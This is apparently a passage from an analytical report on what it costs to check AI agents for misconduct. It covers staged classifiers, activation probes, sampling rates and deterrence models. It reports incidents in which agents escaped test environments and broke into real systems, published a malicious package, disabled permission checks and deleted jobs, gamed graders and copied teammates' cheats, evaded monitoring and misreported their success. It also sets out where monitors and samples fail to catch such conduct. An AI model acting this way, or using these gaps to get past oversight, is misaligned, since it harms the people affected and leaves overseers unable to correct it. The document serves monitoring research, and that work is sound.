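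None of these studies measures how recall of agents' misconduct changes with the overhead ratio and then repeats the measurement with more capable agents. Such an experiment would hold the false alarm rate constant, test checkers with overhead ratios from 0.01 to 1, and find the lowest ratio that gives, say, 90% recall. If that ratio stayed near 0.1 through several generations of agents, checking could continue to cost much less than the work, but if it rose to 0.3 and then to 0.9, checking would cost nearly as much as the work.

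The experiment would also need a set of cases in which the researchers know about all the misconduct, including any that every checker missed. They could plant misconduct themselves, but it may be easier to spot than real misconduct. Real cases are rare. If serious misconduct occurs once in 100,000 runs, collecting 100 examples would take about 10 million runs, and someone would still have to find the examples among them.

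## Whether cheap first-stage screens can do most of the checking

Most of what agents do is harmless, so a checker that examines every run equally closely spends most of its compute on harmless runs. Staged screening reduces this waste by applying a low-compute check to every run and reserving more intensive checks for the runs it flags. Anthropic has used it to screen conversations for dangerous content with roughly 1% of the compute that the conversations use. OpenAI also checks its agents in stages, but it puts the compute required at about 20%.

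### The cost of two stages

The first checker gives each item, such as a conversation or an agent's run, a score. If the score is below a threshold, the checking ends there. If it is above, a second checker examines the item and decides whether to block it or alert someone. The average cost is

cost per item = c1 + e × c2

Here c1 is the cost of the first check, c2 is the cost of the second, and e is the share of items the first stage escalates. A mistaken flag at the first stage only triggers the second check, so the developer can set the threshold low and use a small model that is often wrong.

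*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Anthropic. It checks conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic trains it on examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what the model may discuss. The first stage costs about a third as much as the second and sends it about 10% of conversations. If the first check costs 1 unit and the second costs 3, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units per conversation, less than half the cost of running the second check on every conversation.

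The cheap first stage accounts for 1 of those 1.3 units, or about 77% of the total. Escalating half as many conversations would lower the average from 1.3 units to 1.15, while halving the cost of the first stage would lower it to 0.8.

### Activation probes as the first stage

An activation probe brings c1 close to zero. For every token, each layer of a model produces a list of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and a constant to get a total z, and turns the total into a probability:

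probability of harm = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much computation a probe adds to Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. By their count, the model has 46 layers that each produce 4,096 numbers per token. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. Gemma itself needs about 54 billion, so the probe adds less than a thousandth of 1%.

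A probe has to judge a reply while the model is still writing it, but its training labels describe whole conversations. If two conversations share a harmless opening and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that opening. Anthropic's method gives most of the weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so the opening has little effect on training. It also averages the score over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word doesn't raise an alarm.

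Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with two separate classifiers, setting all three to flag 0.1% of a collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe did better than the small classifier that had served as the first stage, and almost as well as the second-stage classifier, which is based on Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. In 2025, Anthropic had found that probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model they monitored.

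The errors of the probe and the Haiku classifier also overlapped less than those of the two separate classifiers. Language models tend to miss the same things, so pairing a language model with a probe may be more useful than pairing it with a second language model. Anthropic keeps the probe's score when it escalates a conversation, and bases the final decision on a nearly equal mix of that score and the classifier's.

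The probe escalated about 5.5% of conversations on real traffic. With c1 at about zero, the average cost is 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units, roughly an eighth of the earlier 1.3. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

### From 23.7% to about 1%

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of these classifiers increased compute costs by 23.7%. It used one model to read the user's request and another to read the reply. Anthropic then built a single "exchange classifier" that reads both together, which worked better but cost 50% more than the previous generation. Adding a cheap first stage, along with newer models and more efficient software, cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. Replacing that first stage with a probe brought the total reduction to a factor of more than 40.

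The table shows Cunningham and colleagues' comparison. The third column is a rough conversion that assumes the previous-generation system also added 23.7%.

| System | Compute, with the previous generation as 100 | Approximate overhead | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 23.7% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 36% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate models | 27.8 | 6.6% | 0.036% |
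| Probe, then separate model | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.050% |

Staging accounts for only part of the saving. The updated second-stage classifier, used alone, already cost a third as much as the exchange classifier, so adding the separate first stage cut the cost by a further factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts a factor of about 2.3, but the sizes and shares that go into it are approximate.

The last row is close to Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The percentage depends on the model being guarded, so the same second-stage classifier would add about 3% for a model that used a third as much compute as Opus 4.

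The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, recording its decisions without acting on them. Anthropic compares this rate with 0.38% for the original classifiers, a drop of 87%. But the previous-generation system in the table refused only 0.073% of queries, and the two-stage system without a probe refused fewer than the final system. The probe therefore mainly made the system cheaper to run. Some of the refused requests may have been dangerous, in which case the false alarm rate was below 0.05%.

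The cheapest system also had the lowest rate of serious failures in Anthropic's tests. But the three newer systems had only one, two and five such failures, so their ranking could easily be due to chance.

### Dangerous content and misconduct

These classifiers have a narrower job than a checker of agents. The conversation is mostly enough to show whether a reply explains how to make nerve gas, but judging whether an agent was wrong to delete a folder requires knowing what the user asked for, what the folder contained and whether a backup existed. Anthropic could also generate training examples from a list of forbidden subjects, while a developer would struggle to list all the ways an agent might misbehave.

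Agents' records can also be many times longer than the 20,000 tokens to which Cunningham and colleagues cut the conversations in their probe experiments. A probe that averages its score over the whole text may miss a short harmful passage, because 100 tokens are only 0.1% of a 100,000-token record. Google DeepMind found that probes of this kind, trained on short texts, missed 99% of harmful requests in long ones. A redesigned probe that picks out the highest-scoring stretch of text missed only 3%.

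A model can also screen its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude writes a compact assessment that includes the type of harm, a priority score and a one-sentence explanation. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with that classifier, so they don't count harmful conversations that both missed.

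Self-assessment is cheap because the model can reread the conversation from the cache. In the earlier 100-step example, a 100-token assessment would cost about $0.044, or 1.3% of the agent's bill. Unlike a probe, it also gives a reason that the next stage can use. But Anthropic uses it to find people who misuse Claude. If the agent itself has misbehaved, the method relies on that agent to report its own misbehaviour.

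### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for judging agents' conduct. For sensitive work, the system adds a fourth layer after the probes, the AI reviewer and the investigating agent. This layer compares the agent's record with network logs, other system data and information from past incidents before deciding whether to alert a person. The comparison can reveal things missing from the agent's record, such as a connection to an outside server.

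NDTV Profit describes two types of investigating agents. Security investigators look for events that need a quick response, such as an escape from a test environment. Alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. Staff typically hear about urgent cases within 15 minutes of the first alert, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically. In September 2026 a model reached the internet from a supposedly isolated training environment. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

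OpenAI sets its probes to catch as much misconduct as possible, which causes more false alarms. It also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that the company is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

Reviewing that sample can be a large part of the cost. If OpenAI's probes flagged 5.5% of activity, as Anthropic's do, the random sample would raise the share escalated to about 10.2% and nearly double the reviewer's work. It would catch few of the problems that the probes miss, since each has only a one-in-twenty chance of being in the sample. The sample is mainly useful for measuring how much the probes miss.

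Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's most advanced models and its staff's use of Codex, the company's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes, which may mean they would flag too much of this work to be useful. A probe that escalated 90% of runs, for example, would spare the reviewer only 10% of the work.

For both kinds of work, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. The checks use compute, but training doesn't have to wait for each investigation.

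According to Diario TI, OpenAI uses the system to monitor every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as well as all internal Codex traffic. In November OpenAI added that it monitors its most advanced models in all internal deployments that use tools, and in most external settings.

### Why one company reports 1% and the other 20%

OpenAI published its 20% estimate in August 2026 and noted that the figure varied substantially between workloads. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson said the estimate reflected internal research. The 20% is a share of the inference compute (the compute models use when they run) that OpenAI monitors. Reinforcement learning also uses compute to update the model's parameters. If running the model took 70% of a training run's compute, checking would add about 14% to the run's total compute.

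The difference between the two companies' figures comes mostly from what happens after the first stage. If the first stage uses no extra compute, the overhead ratio is e × c2, where c2 is now the second stage's compute relative to that of the work being checked. Anthropic's figures of 1% overhead and 5.5% escalation imply a c2 of about 0.18, so checking a conversation a second time takes less than a fifth of the compute used to produce it. OpenAI's later stages may read a long history, reason about it and run code. A 20% overhead would mean that the probes escalated 20% of runs if these stages used as much compute as the agent's run on average, or 5% if they used four times as much.

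Work that skips the probes costs more to check. Even a reviewer a tenth of the agent's size has an overhead ratio of about 0.125 if it reads everything, not counting investigations. In August OpenAI described probes as running on every token its models produced, so it may have exempted some work since then. If so, the 20% estimate may be out of date.

The two systems also differ in scope. Anthropic's 1% covers one screen for a few kinds of dangerous content, and ten separate screens of the same kind would add about 10%. The 1% also applies to customers' conversations with a large model, while OpenAI's estimate covers agents that can use tools in research systems. Anthropic's figure is good evidence that checking can cost very little when the developer knows exactly what to look for. OpenAI's 20% is the better guide to the current cost of checking agents' conduct in general, though improved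 probes could reduce it.

### Probes that detect cheating

Probes can already detect reward hacking, a form of misconduct in which a model gets a good score without doing what its developers wanted, for example by copying an answer key. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that develops tools for reading models' internal activity, studied three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. It found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and the test.

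Goodfire looked for a pattern in the models' internal numbers that accompanied cheating. The researchers averaged these numbers for two contrasting groups of simple, made-up coding examples and subtracted one average from the other. They then searched ordinary internet text for passages that strongly produced the same pattern. One described computer makers who design machines to be fast only during speed tests. The pattern therefore seems to represent something like gaming a measure, and doesn't depend on details of the code.

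Probes built on this signal worked on data well beyond their training examples and caught cases that checkers reading the chain of thought had missed. This is encouraging because newer agents write down less of their reasoning. The probes also come closer to judging an agent's conduct than Anthropic's screen for dangerous content does, although reward hacking is only one kind of misconduct. A probe that detects cheating on tests may miss an agent that misunderstands its instructions and reads a confidential file.

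The high rate of cheating limits the savings from staged screening. If 60% of runs involve reward hacking and the probe catches nearly all of them, the second stage must examine more than half of all runs. A developer could instead act directly on the probe's result, for example by pausing the run, or use it to find and fix training tasks that encourage cheating.

Goodfire argues that having a second language model judge agents' outputs is slow and prohibitively expensive. It points to a recent Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents that covered 481 million transcripts. If the transcripts averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 960 billion tokens. GPT-6 Luna could read them for about $96,000 at its public price, which a large developer could easily afford, while GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $7.7 million. At 100,000 tokens each, the costs would rise to $4.8 million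 and $385 million. A small model could therefore read even a very large collection, but it would probably catch fewer problems than a larger one.

### Problems that the first stage misses

If the first stage misses a problem, that problem never reaches the later stages, so spending more on them can't recover it. If the first stage flags 95% of real problems and the second recognises 90% of those it receives, the system catches 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, of real problems. That is an upper limit, because the people who read the alerts may dismiss some real problems too. With four stages that each pass on 95% of the problems they receive, the total falls to about 81%.

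Shared blind spots do less harm in a staged system than when a developer adds a second checker to catch what the first one missed. A staged system catches a problem only if both checkers flag it, so it is better if they miss the same ones. Suppose the second checker would catch 90% of all problems if it examined everything, and the first stage misses 5%. If the second checker would have missed all of that 5% anyway, the system still catches 90%.

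The developer can lower the first stage's threshold to miss fewer problems, but this also escalates more harmless activity. Suppose a lower threshold raises the first stage's recall from 95% to 99% and the share of activity escalated from 5% to 20%. The whole system's recall rises from about 86% to 89%. If the first stage is a probe that costs almost nothing, the total cost of checking quadruples. If the first stage costs a third as much as the second, the total rises by only about 40%, though from a much higher starting point.

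### Rare misconduct and false alarms

Even a very accurate screen produces mostly false alarms if the misconduct is rare enough. The share of alerts that are real is

share real = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × a)

Here b is the share of runs with misconduct, r is recall and a is the false alarm rate. The table applies this to a million runs, with a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Runs with misconduct | Real problems flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
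|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 18,000 | 980 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Some misconduct is common enough for the first row to apply. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by Selena Zhang for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding agent sessions. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. Some agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Most alarms from a screen for these behaviours would be real. Misconduct that could cause a disaster is probably much rarer, so it is closer to the last row.

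Investigating the thousand false alarms in that row need not take much compute. If an AI investigator uses three times as much compute on each one as the original run did, the total equals the compute of 3,000 runs, or 0.3% of the million. People would find it harder to keep up, because at half an hour each they would need 500 hours.

Automated investigators can reduce that work. If one dismisses 99% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the real problems it receives, people would see about ten false alarms and eight real cases, although the system's overall recall would fall from 90% to 81%. This assumes that the investigator can easily recognise the first checker's mistakes. If many of the false alarms come from work that looks suspicious to any checker, such as an engineer's authorised security tests, the investigator might dismiss only 80%, leaving people 200 false alarms to read for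 the same eight real cases.

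## Whether checking a sample of agent activity is enough

Staged screening still runs at least a cheap check on every item. A developer can save more by checking only some runs, because the cost falls in proportion to coverage. A checker the same size as the agent has an overhead ratio of 1.25 if it reads every run and 0.0025 if it reads 0.2% of runs. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that network security teams began sampling when traffic outgrew their tools, for example by logging one data packet in every thousand.

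A sample can easily miss any single bad run, so its value depends on how often the misconduct recurs. If q is the sampling rate, r is the checker's recall and n is the number of bad runs, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − qr)^n

The formula assumes that the developer picks runs at random and that the checker's misses are independent. With perfect recall, the developer has a 95% chance of catching at least one bad run after about 59 have occurred at a 5% sampling rate, or about 1,500 at 0.2%. The average number of bad runs up to and including the first one caught is 1/(qr), which with perfect recall is 20 at 5% and 500 at 0.2%. If each bad run did $1,000 of harm, the total by the first catch would average $20,000 at the 5% rate and $500,000 at the 0.2% rate.

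### The rates that Anthropic used

These two rates are close to real practice. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, with data up to 15 July, describes how its monitors sample internal traffic. A security blog's analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the rates, and Diario TI (2026) also gives the 0.2% figure. The last two columns of the table show the formula's results.

| Internal traffic | Share checked | Bad items for a 95% chance, perfect recall | Same, 50% recall |
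|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent software | All | 1 | 5 |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | 25% | 11 | 23 |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 59 | 119 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | about 1,500 | about 3,000 |
| Everything else | 0.02% | about 15,000 | about 30,000 |

The rates appear to apply to single calls to the model, and a run may contain hundreds of calls. In the rows where the checker reads the prompt as well as the reply, it can catch misbehavior from a later call, because each prompt normally contains the run so far. If an agent misbehaves and then makes 60 more calls, a 0.2% sample has about an 11% chance of including at least one of them. This overlap between prompts also explains how Anthropic could check a quarter of high-impact calls and still read roughly half of the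 text from its agent software at some point.

Low recall can undo this advantage. Diario TI reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's monitor flagged about 50% of the actions in an incident with Claude Mythos 5 when it wasn't given the model's reasoning, and about 1% when it was. The model's justifications may have made the monitor less likely to flag the actions. At a 0.2% sampling rate, a drop in recall from 50% to 1% would raise the number of bad actions needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one from about 3,000 to about 150,000.

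### Six bad runs among 141,006

Both accounts say the summer's cybersecurity incidents occurred in the traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of them. Claude models were attempting hacking exercises, and their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access. The test environment was connected to the internet, however, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's production data.

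Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006. A 0.2% sample of whole runs, or about 280, would have had a 1.2% chance of including at least one of the six. A 5% sample would have had a 26% chance. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to read 39% of the runs, or about 55,000.

The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic began a full review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. The office of US Rep. Casar wrote in a letter that nothing Anthropic had disclosed suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

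Sampling probably saved little money here. At 100,000 tokens per run, GPT-6 Luna could read all 141,006 runs for about $1,400 at its public price, and GPT-6.2 Astra could for about $113,000. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its best models as agents, so the 0.2% rate may be out of date.

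### How a small sample can deter

Tax authorities audit only a small share of returns, and the prospect of an audit keeps many other people honest. In the model from Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*, a person breaks a rule if the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it, so a 1% chance of a $1,000 fine deters about as well as a 10% chance of a $100 fine. Inspections are expensive and larger fines cost little to impose, so an authority can save money by inspecting less and raising fines.

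The inspection game, which mathematicians developed in the 1960s for arms control, adds an inspector who also responds to incentives. Suppose that an agent gains g from misconduct that nobody detects and loses b if a checker catches it. If the developer inspects a share q of runs with perfect recall, the agent's average gain from misconduct is

(1 − q) × g − q × b

Suppose an agent gains g if it misbehaves undetected and loses b if it is caught. If the developer inspects a fraction q of runs and the checker catches all misbehavior in them, the agent's expected gain from misbehaving is (1 − q)g − qb, which is zero when q = g / (g + b). With g = 1 and b = 9, inspecting 10% of runs removes the incentive to misbehave. If the checker catches only 50% of the misbehavior in the runs it inspects, the developer has to inspect 20% of runs. If it catches less than 10%, even inspecting every run isn't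 enough.

Suppose that each inspection costs the developer $1 and that catching a violation saves it $100. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if more than 1% of runs contain violations. If violations were rarer, the developer would stop inspecting and agents would start to cheat, while if they were more common, it would inspect every run and agents would stop cheating. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which the developer randomly inspects 10% of runs and agents randomly cheat in 1% of all runs.

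If the cost of an inspection falls to 50 cents, the violation rate falls to 0.5%, but the developer still inspects 10% of runs because that rate depends only on what the agent gains and loses. If the inspection cost is unchanged and the penalty rises from 9 to 99, the inspection rate falls to 1% and the violation rate stays at 1%. With the penalty at 9, the developer could do better by committing to inspect slightly more than 10% of runs, whatever it finds. Agents would then have no reason to cheat, but the developer would have to keep paying for inspections that almost never found anything.

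Robert Townsend's 1979 work on costly state verification is about which reports to audit. In his basic model, a lender has to pay for an audit to see how much a borrower has earned. The best contract is a loan with a fixed repayment, and the lender audits only borrowers who say they can't pay. A borrower who pays in full needs no audit because the lender already has the money. An agent, however, earns its reward by claiming to have finished its task, and that claim may be false. A developer following Townsend's logic would therefore have to audit reported successes, which could be most of the runs.

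### Whether AI agents respond to the risk of detection

Becker's argument works only if the offender wants to avoid the penalty. A developer can shut down or retrain a model, but a model with no preference against either loses nothing, so b is zero and the required inspection rate is 100%. The same is true if the developer's only response to a detected cheat is to reject the work, and the agent would have failed the task without cheating.

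Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem. If a cheat earns a reward of 1 when it succeeds and −9 when a checker catches it, inspecting more than 10% of training runs makes cheating less rewarding on average than an honest failure that earns zero. Training then favours honesty even if the threat of punishment doesn't deter the model. But training on a checker's verdicts can also teach a model to conceal misconduct, which lowers the checker's recall.

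Deterrence outside training also depends on what the agent knows about how it is checked. Anthropic's risk report says that models may understand their oversight better than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. An agent might behave well because it knows it faces a 10% chance of inspection, but that gives it no reason to behave well on a kind of work it knows nobody inspects.

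Other misconduct comes from a mistaken belief, which the threat of inspection does little to change. In one of the cybersecurity incidents, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but convinced itself that it was in a simulation. It published the package, and fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it.

Even an agent that responds to penalties may need only one bad run to do harm. Checking a sample catches that run with probability qr, which is 0.2% at the lower sampling rate with perfect recall, and may catch it only after the damage is done. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent launched other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was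 not monitoring any of these agents and learned of the problem from the deletion itself. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

### What one detection reveals about other copies

Sampling works better for AI agents than for people in one respect. Catching one tax cheat reveals little about other taxpayers, but thousands of agents may be copies of the same model and share its dispositions. A developer that catches one agent misbehaving can look for the same fault in all of them, and may be able to correct it in a single round of training.

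The sample needed to discover a shared fault also doesn't grow with the number of agents. If a fault appears in a share v of runs, and the checker recognizes it in a share r of the faulty runs it reads, a developer has to check about 3 / (v × r) runs for a 95% chance of finding it. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 bypassed safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Finding a fault that appears in 0.01% of runs takes a sample of about 30,000, assuming perfect recall. That is 3% of a million runs but only 0.003% of a billion. The cost of checking per agent run therefore falls as a company uses more agents, although a billion runs would contain 100,000 faulty ones.

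Anthropic's risk report uses a version of this argument. As Zvi Mowshowitz describes it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a model planning serious harm would have to think about the plan so often that monitoring would probably catch it doing so at least once. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic overlooked the three break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. A new fault could also look much like the minor misbehaviour that developers already tolerate, so reviewers might see it in a sample without recognising its importance.

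A developer that keeps its transcripts can check a sample from day to day and pay for a full search only when the sample turns up a problem. After the three incidents, Anthropic searched far more widely, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company found four incidents in total, all in evaluations built by the same partner.

The first detection can take a long time, however. Diario TI reports that Claude submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July and that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. Copies of a model can also behave differently in different settings, so a sample of agents working alone may not show how they behave in a team.

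### When one cheat leads to others

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how agents respond to a teammate's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents in teams could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on six commercial models, although about 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

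Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One accepted example raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Copied cheating is a serious problem for sampling if unchecked work counts as accepted. Suppose one agent in a team of 16 cheats and the sample misses it. If all 15 teammates see the accepted cheat and 94% of them copy it, the team soon has about 15 cheaters. A 5% sample had only a 5% chance of catching the first cheat. It has a 54% chance of catching at least one of the 15, but by then the cheating has already spread.

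Catching a cheat only partly stops other agents from copying it. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one in the record still cheated. In another experiment, the record showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater. Copying fell only from 96% to 68%, perhaps because an honest agent was certain to fail the test and so had little to lose by cheating.

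Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid arranged agents in networks of 256, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the final share was only 12%. Warnings were less effective once a cheat had been accepted. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record already labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

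Vaid recommends running hidden tests before labelling any work as accepted. A developer that checks only a sample could also mark the rest as unchecked. In one experiment, however, removing the labels alone had little effect. Of 84 agents, 74 still copied the cheat, compared with 81 when the labels were present.

These results probably overstate how easily cheating spreads in ordinary work, because honest agents could not pass the tests and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The effect also weakened when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's written notes. On a new problem, 39% of fresh agents cheated if the previous agent had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if it had seen an empty record. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises a similar doubt about a real incident in which agents shared exploits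 on a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have mainly attracted those agents rather than led others to cheat.

When cheating does spread, it can do so before a delayed review catches it. The technology site tbreak describes an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical statements and one found a flaw in the automatic grader. A way to exploit the flaw spread through a shared library and helped the group clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing the fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they could not stop the exploit. A developer that passed such complaints to a checker would get some extra coverage at almost no cost.

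### Random and risk-weighted samples

Srikumar and Nguyen complain that engineering budgets, rather than risk, now determine what companies monitor. Anthropic uses a range of sampling rates to try to check risky work more heavily, which can catch much more misconduct. Suppose a company has a million runs and can check 50,000. A tenth of the runs involve payments or sensitive systems, and these contain 80% of the serious misconduct. Assuming a check always detects serious misconduct when it is present, a random sample catches 5% of all the serious misconduct. If the company instead uses 45,000 of its checks on the risky tenth and 5,000 on the rest, it catches about 36%.

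This advantage depends on knowing where the risk is. If the risky tenth contained only 2% of the misconduct, the weighted sample would catch about 1.4%, much less than a random sample would. Anthropic's incidents followed this pattern. The company had concentrated on its internal coding agents and later concluded that its monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

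A weighted sample also deters misconduct more in some kinds of work than in others. If misconduct is no longer worthwhile at an inspection rate of 10%, a sample that covers 25% of one kind of work and 0.2% of another removes the incentive in the first and barely changes it in the second. Gaps with no review at all are worse. Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If the gaps fell at random, 90% coverage would catch at least one of two bad runs 99% of the time, again assuming perfect recall. If the gaps always covered the same work, misconduct there would never be caught, however often it was repeated.

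Random checks on supposedly low-risk work are therefore still useful, as is OpenAI's 5% sample of activity that its probes didn't flag. They also help a company estimate how many bad runs it is missing. One bad run in a 0.2% sample suggests about 500 in all traffic, although an estimate based on a single case is very uncertain. A company that finds several bad runs can move that work into a higher tier.

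Concentrating checks on high-risk activity saves less as agents take on more dangerous work. If a tenth of activity is high-risk, a checker the same size as the agent can read all of that tenth at an overhead ratio of 0.125. If the high-risk share rises to 65%, the ratio rises to 0.81.

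## What AI developers and their customers have paid for checking under competition

A rival might choose to avoid the cost of checking at an overhead ratio of 0.81, or even 0.2. If competition sets the level of checking, we would expect developers to have cut safety spending when it got in the way of products, and raised it only when something forced them to. The record since 2023 includes several apparent cuts and one large increase, which OpenAI made in August 2026 while competition was as strong as ever.

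### A pledge that nobody could measure

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to study how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. This compute was for research rather than for monitoring agents, but the pledge is an early test of whether a company keeps to a safety budget when other teams want the same chips.

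About six people familiar with the team said OpenAI never provided anything close to the 20% of its computing power it had promised (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The company set compute budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for more chips between budgets. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

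Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to their claims. Competition may explain only part of the compute shortage. Five sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, although another said the team had struggled to get compute from the start.

The pledge's wording allowed OpenAI to provide very little compute for years. According to one source, the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth. It also covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total then quadrupled, 5% of the 2023 amount would be 1.25% of the new total. A pledge about monitoring would have the same weakness unless the developer specified what the percentage was a share of and when it would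 provide the compute.

### Shorter tests and promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews of new models since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led preparedness there, answered that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

A shorter review can be just as thorough. A set of automated tests that takes 1,000 hours on one machine takes ten hours on 100 machines. People searching for unfamiliar problems can't speed up in the same way, because what they try next depends on what they have just found. To tell whether OpenAI had just saved time or had also caught a smaller share of problems, outsiders would need to know how many problems the longer and shorter reviews caught.

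OpenAI also revised its policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, that month. The framework requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capability before releasing it, and to have safeguards for a model with "Critical" capability even during development. One clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

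A reasonable argument for such a clause is that once a rival sells a dangerous model, OpenAI's restraint prevents less harm and may drive away more customers. But if every developer had the same clause, one careless release could give all of them grounds to relax their restraint.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, withdrawing a commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the world could become less safe. Its new policy lists what Anthropic will do alone and, separately, what it thinks every developer should have to do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has not committed to meeting the second list if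 others don't, and that it can change the policy at any time.

The two documents show that both companies expected a rival's behaviour to affect what they could afford, as the race models predict. Neither document proves that a developer cut its monitoring.

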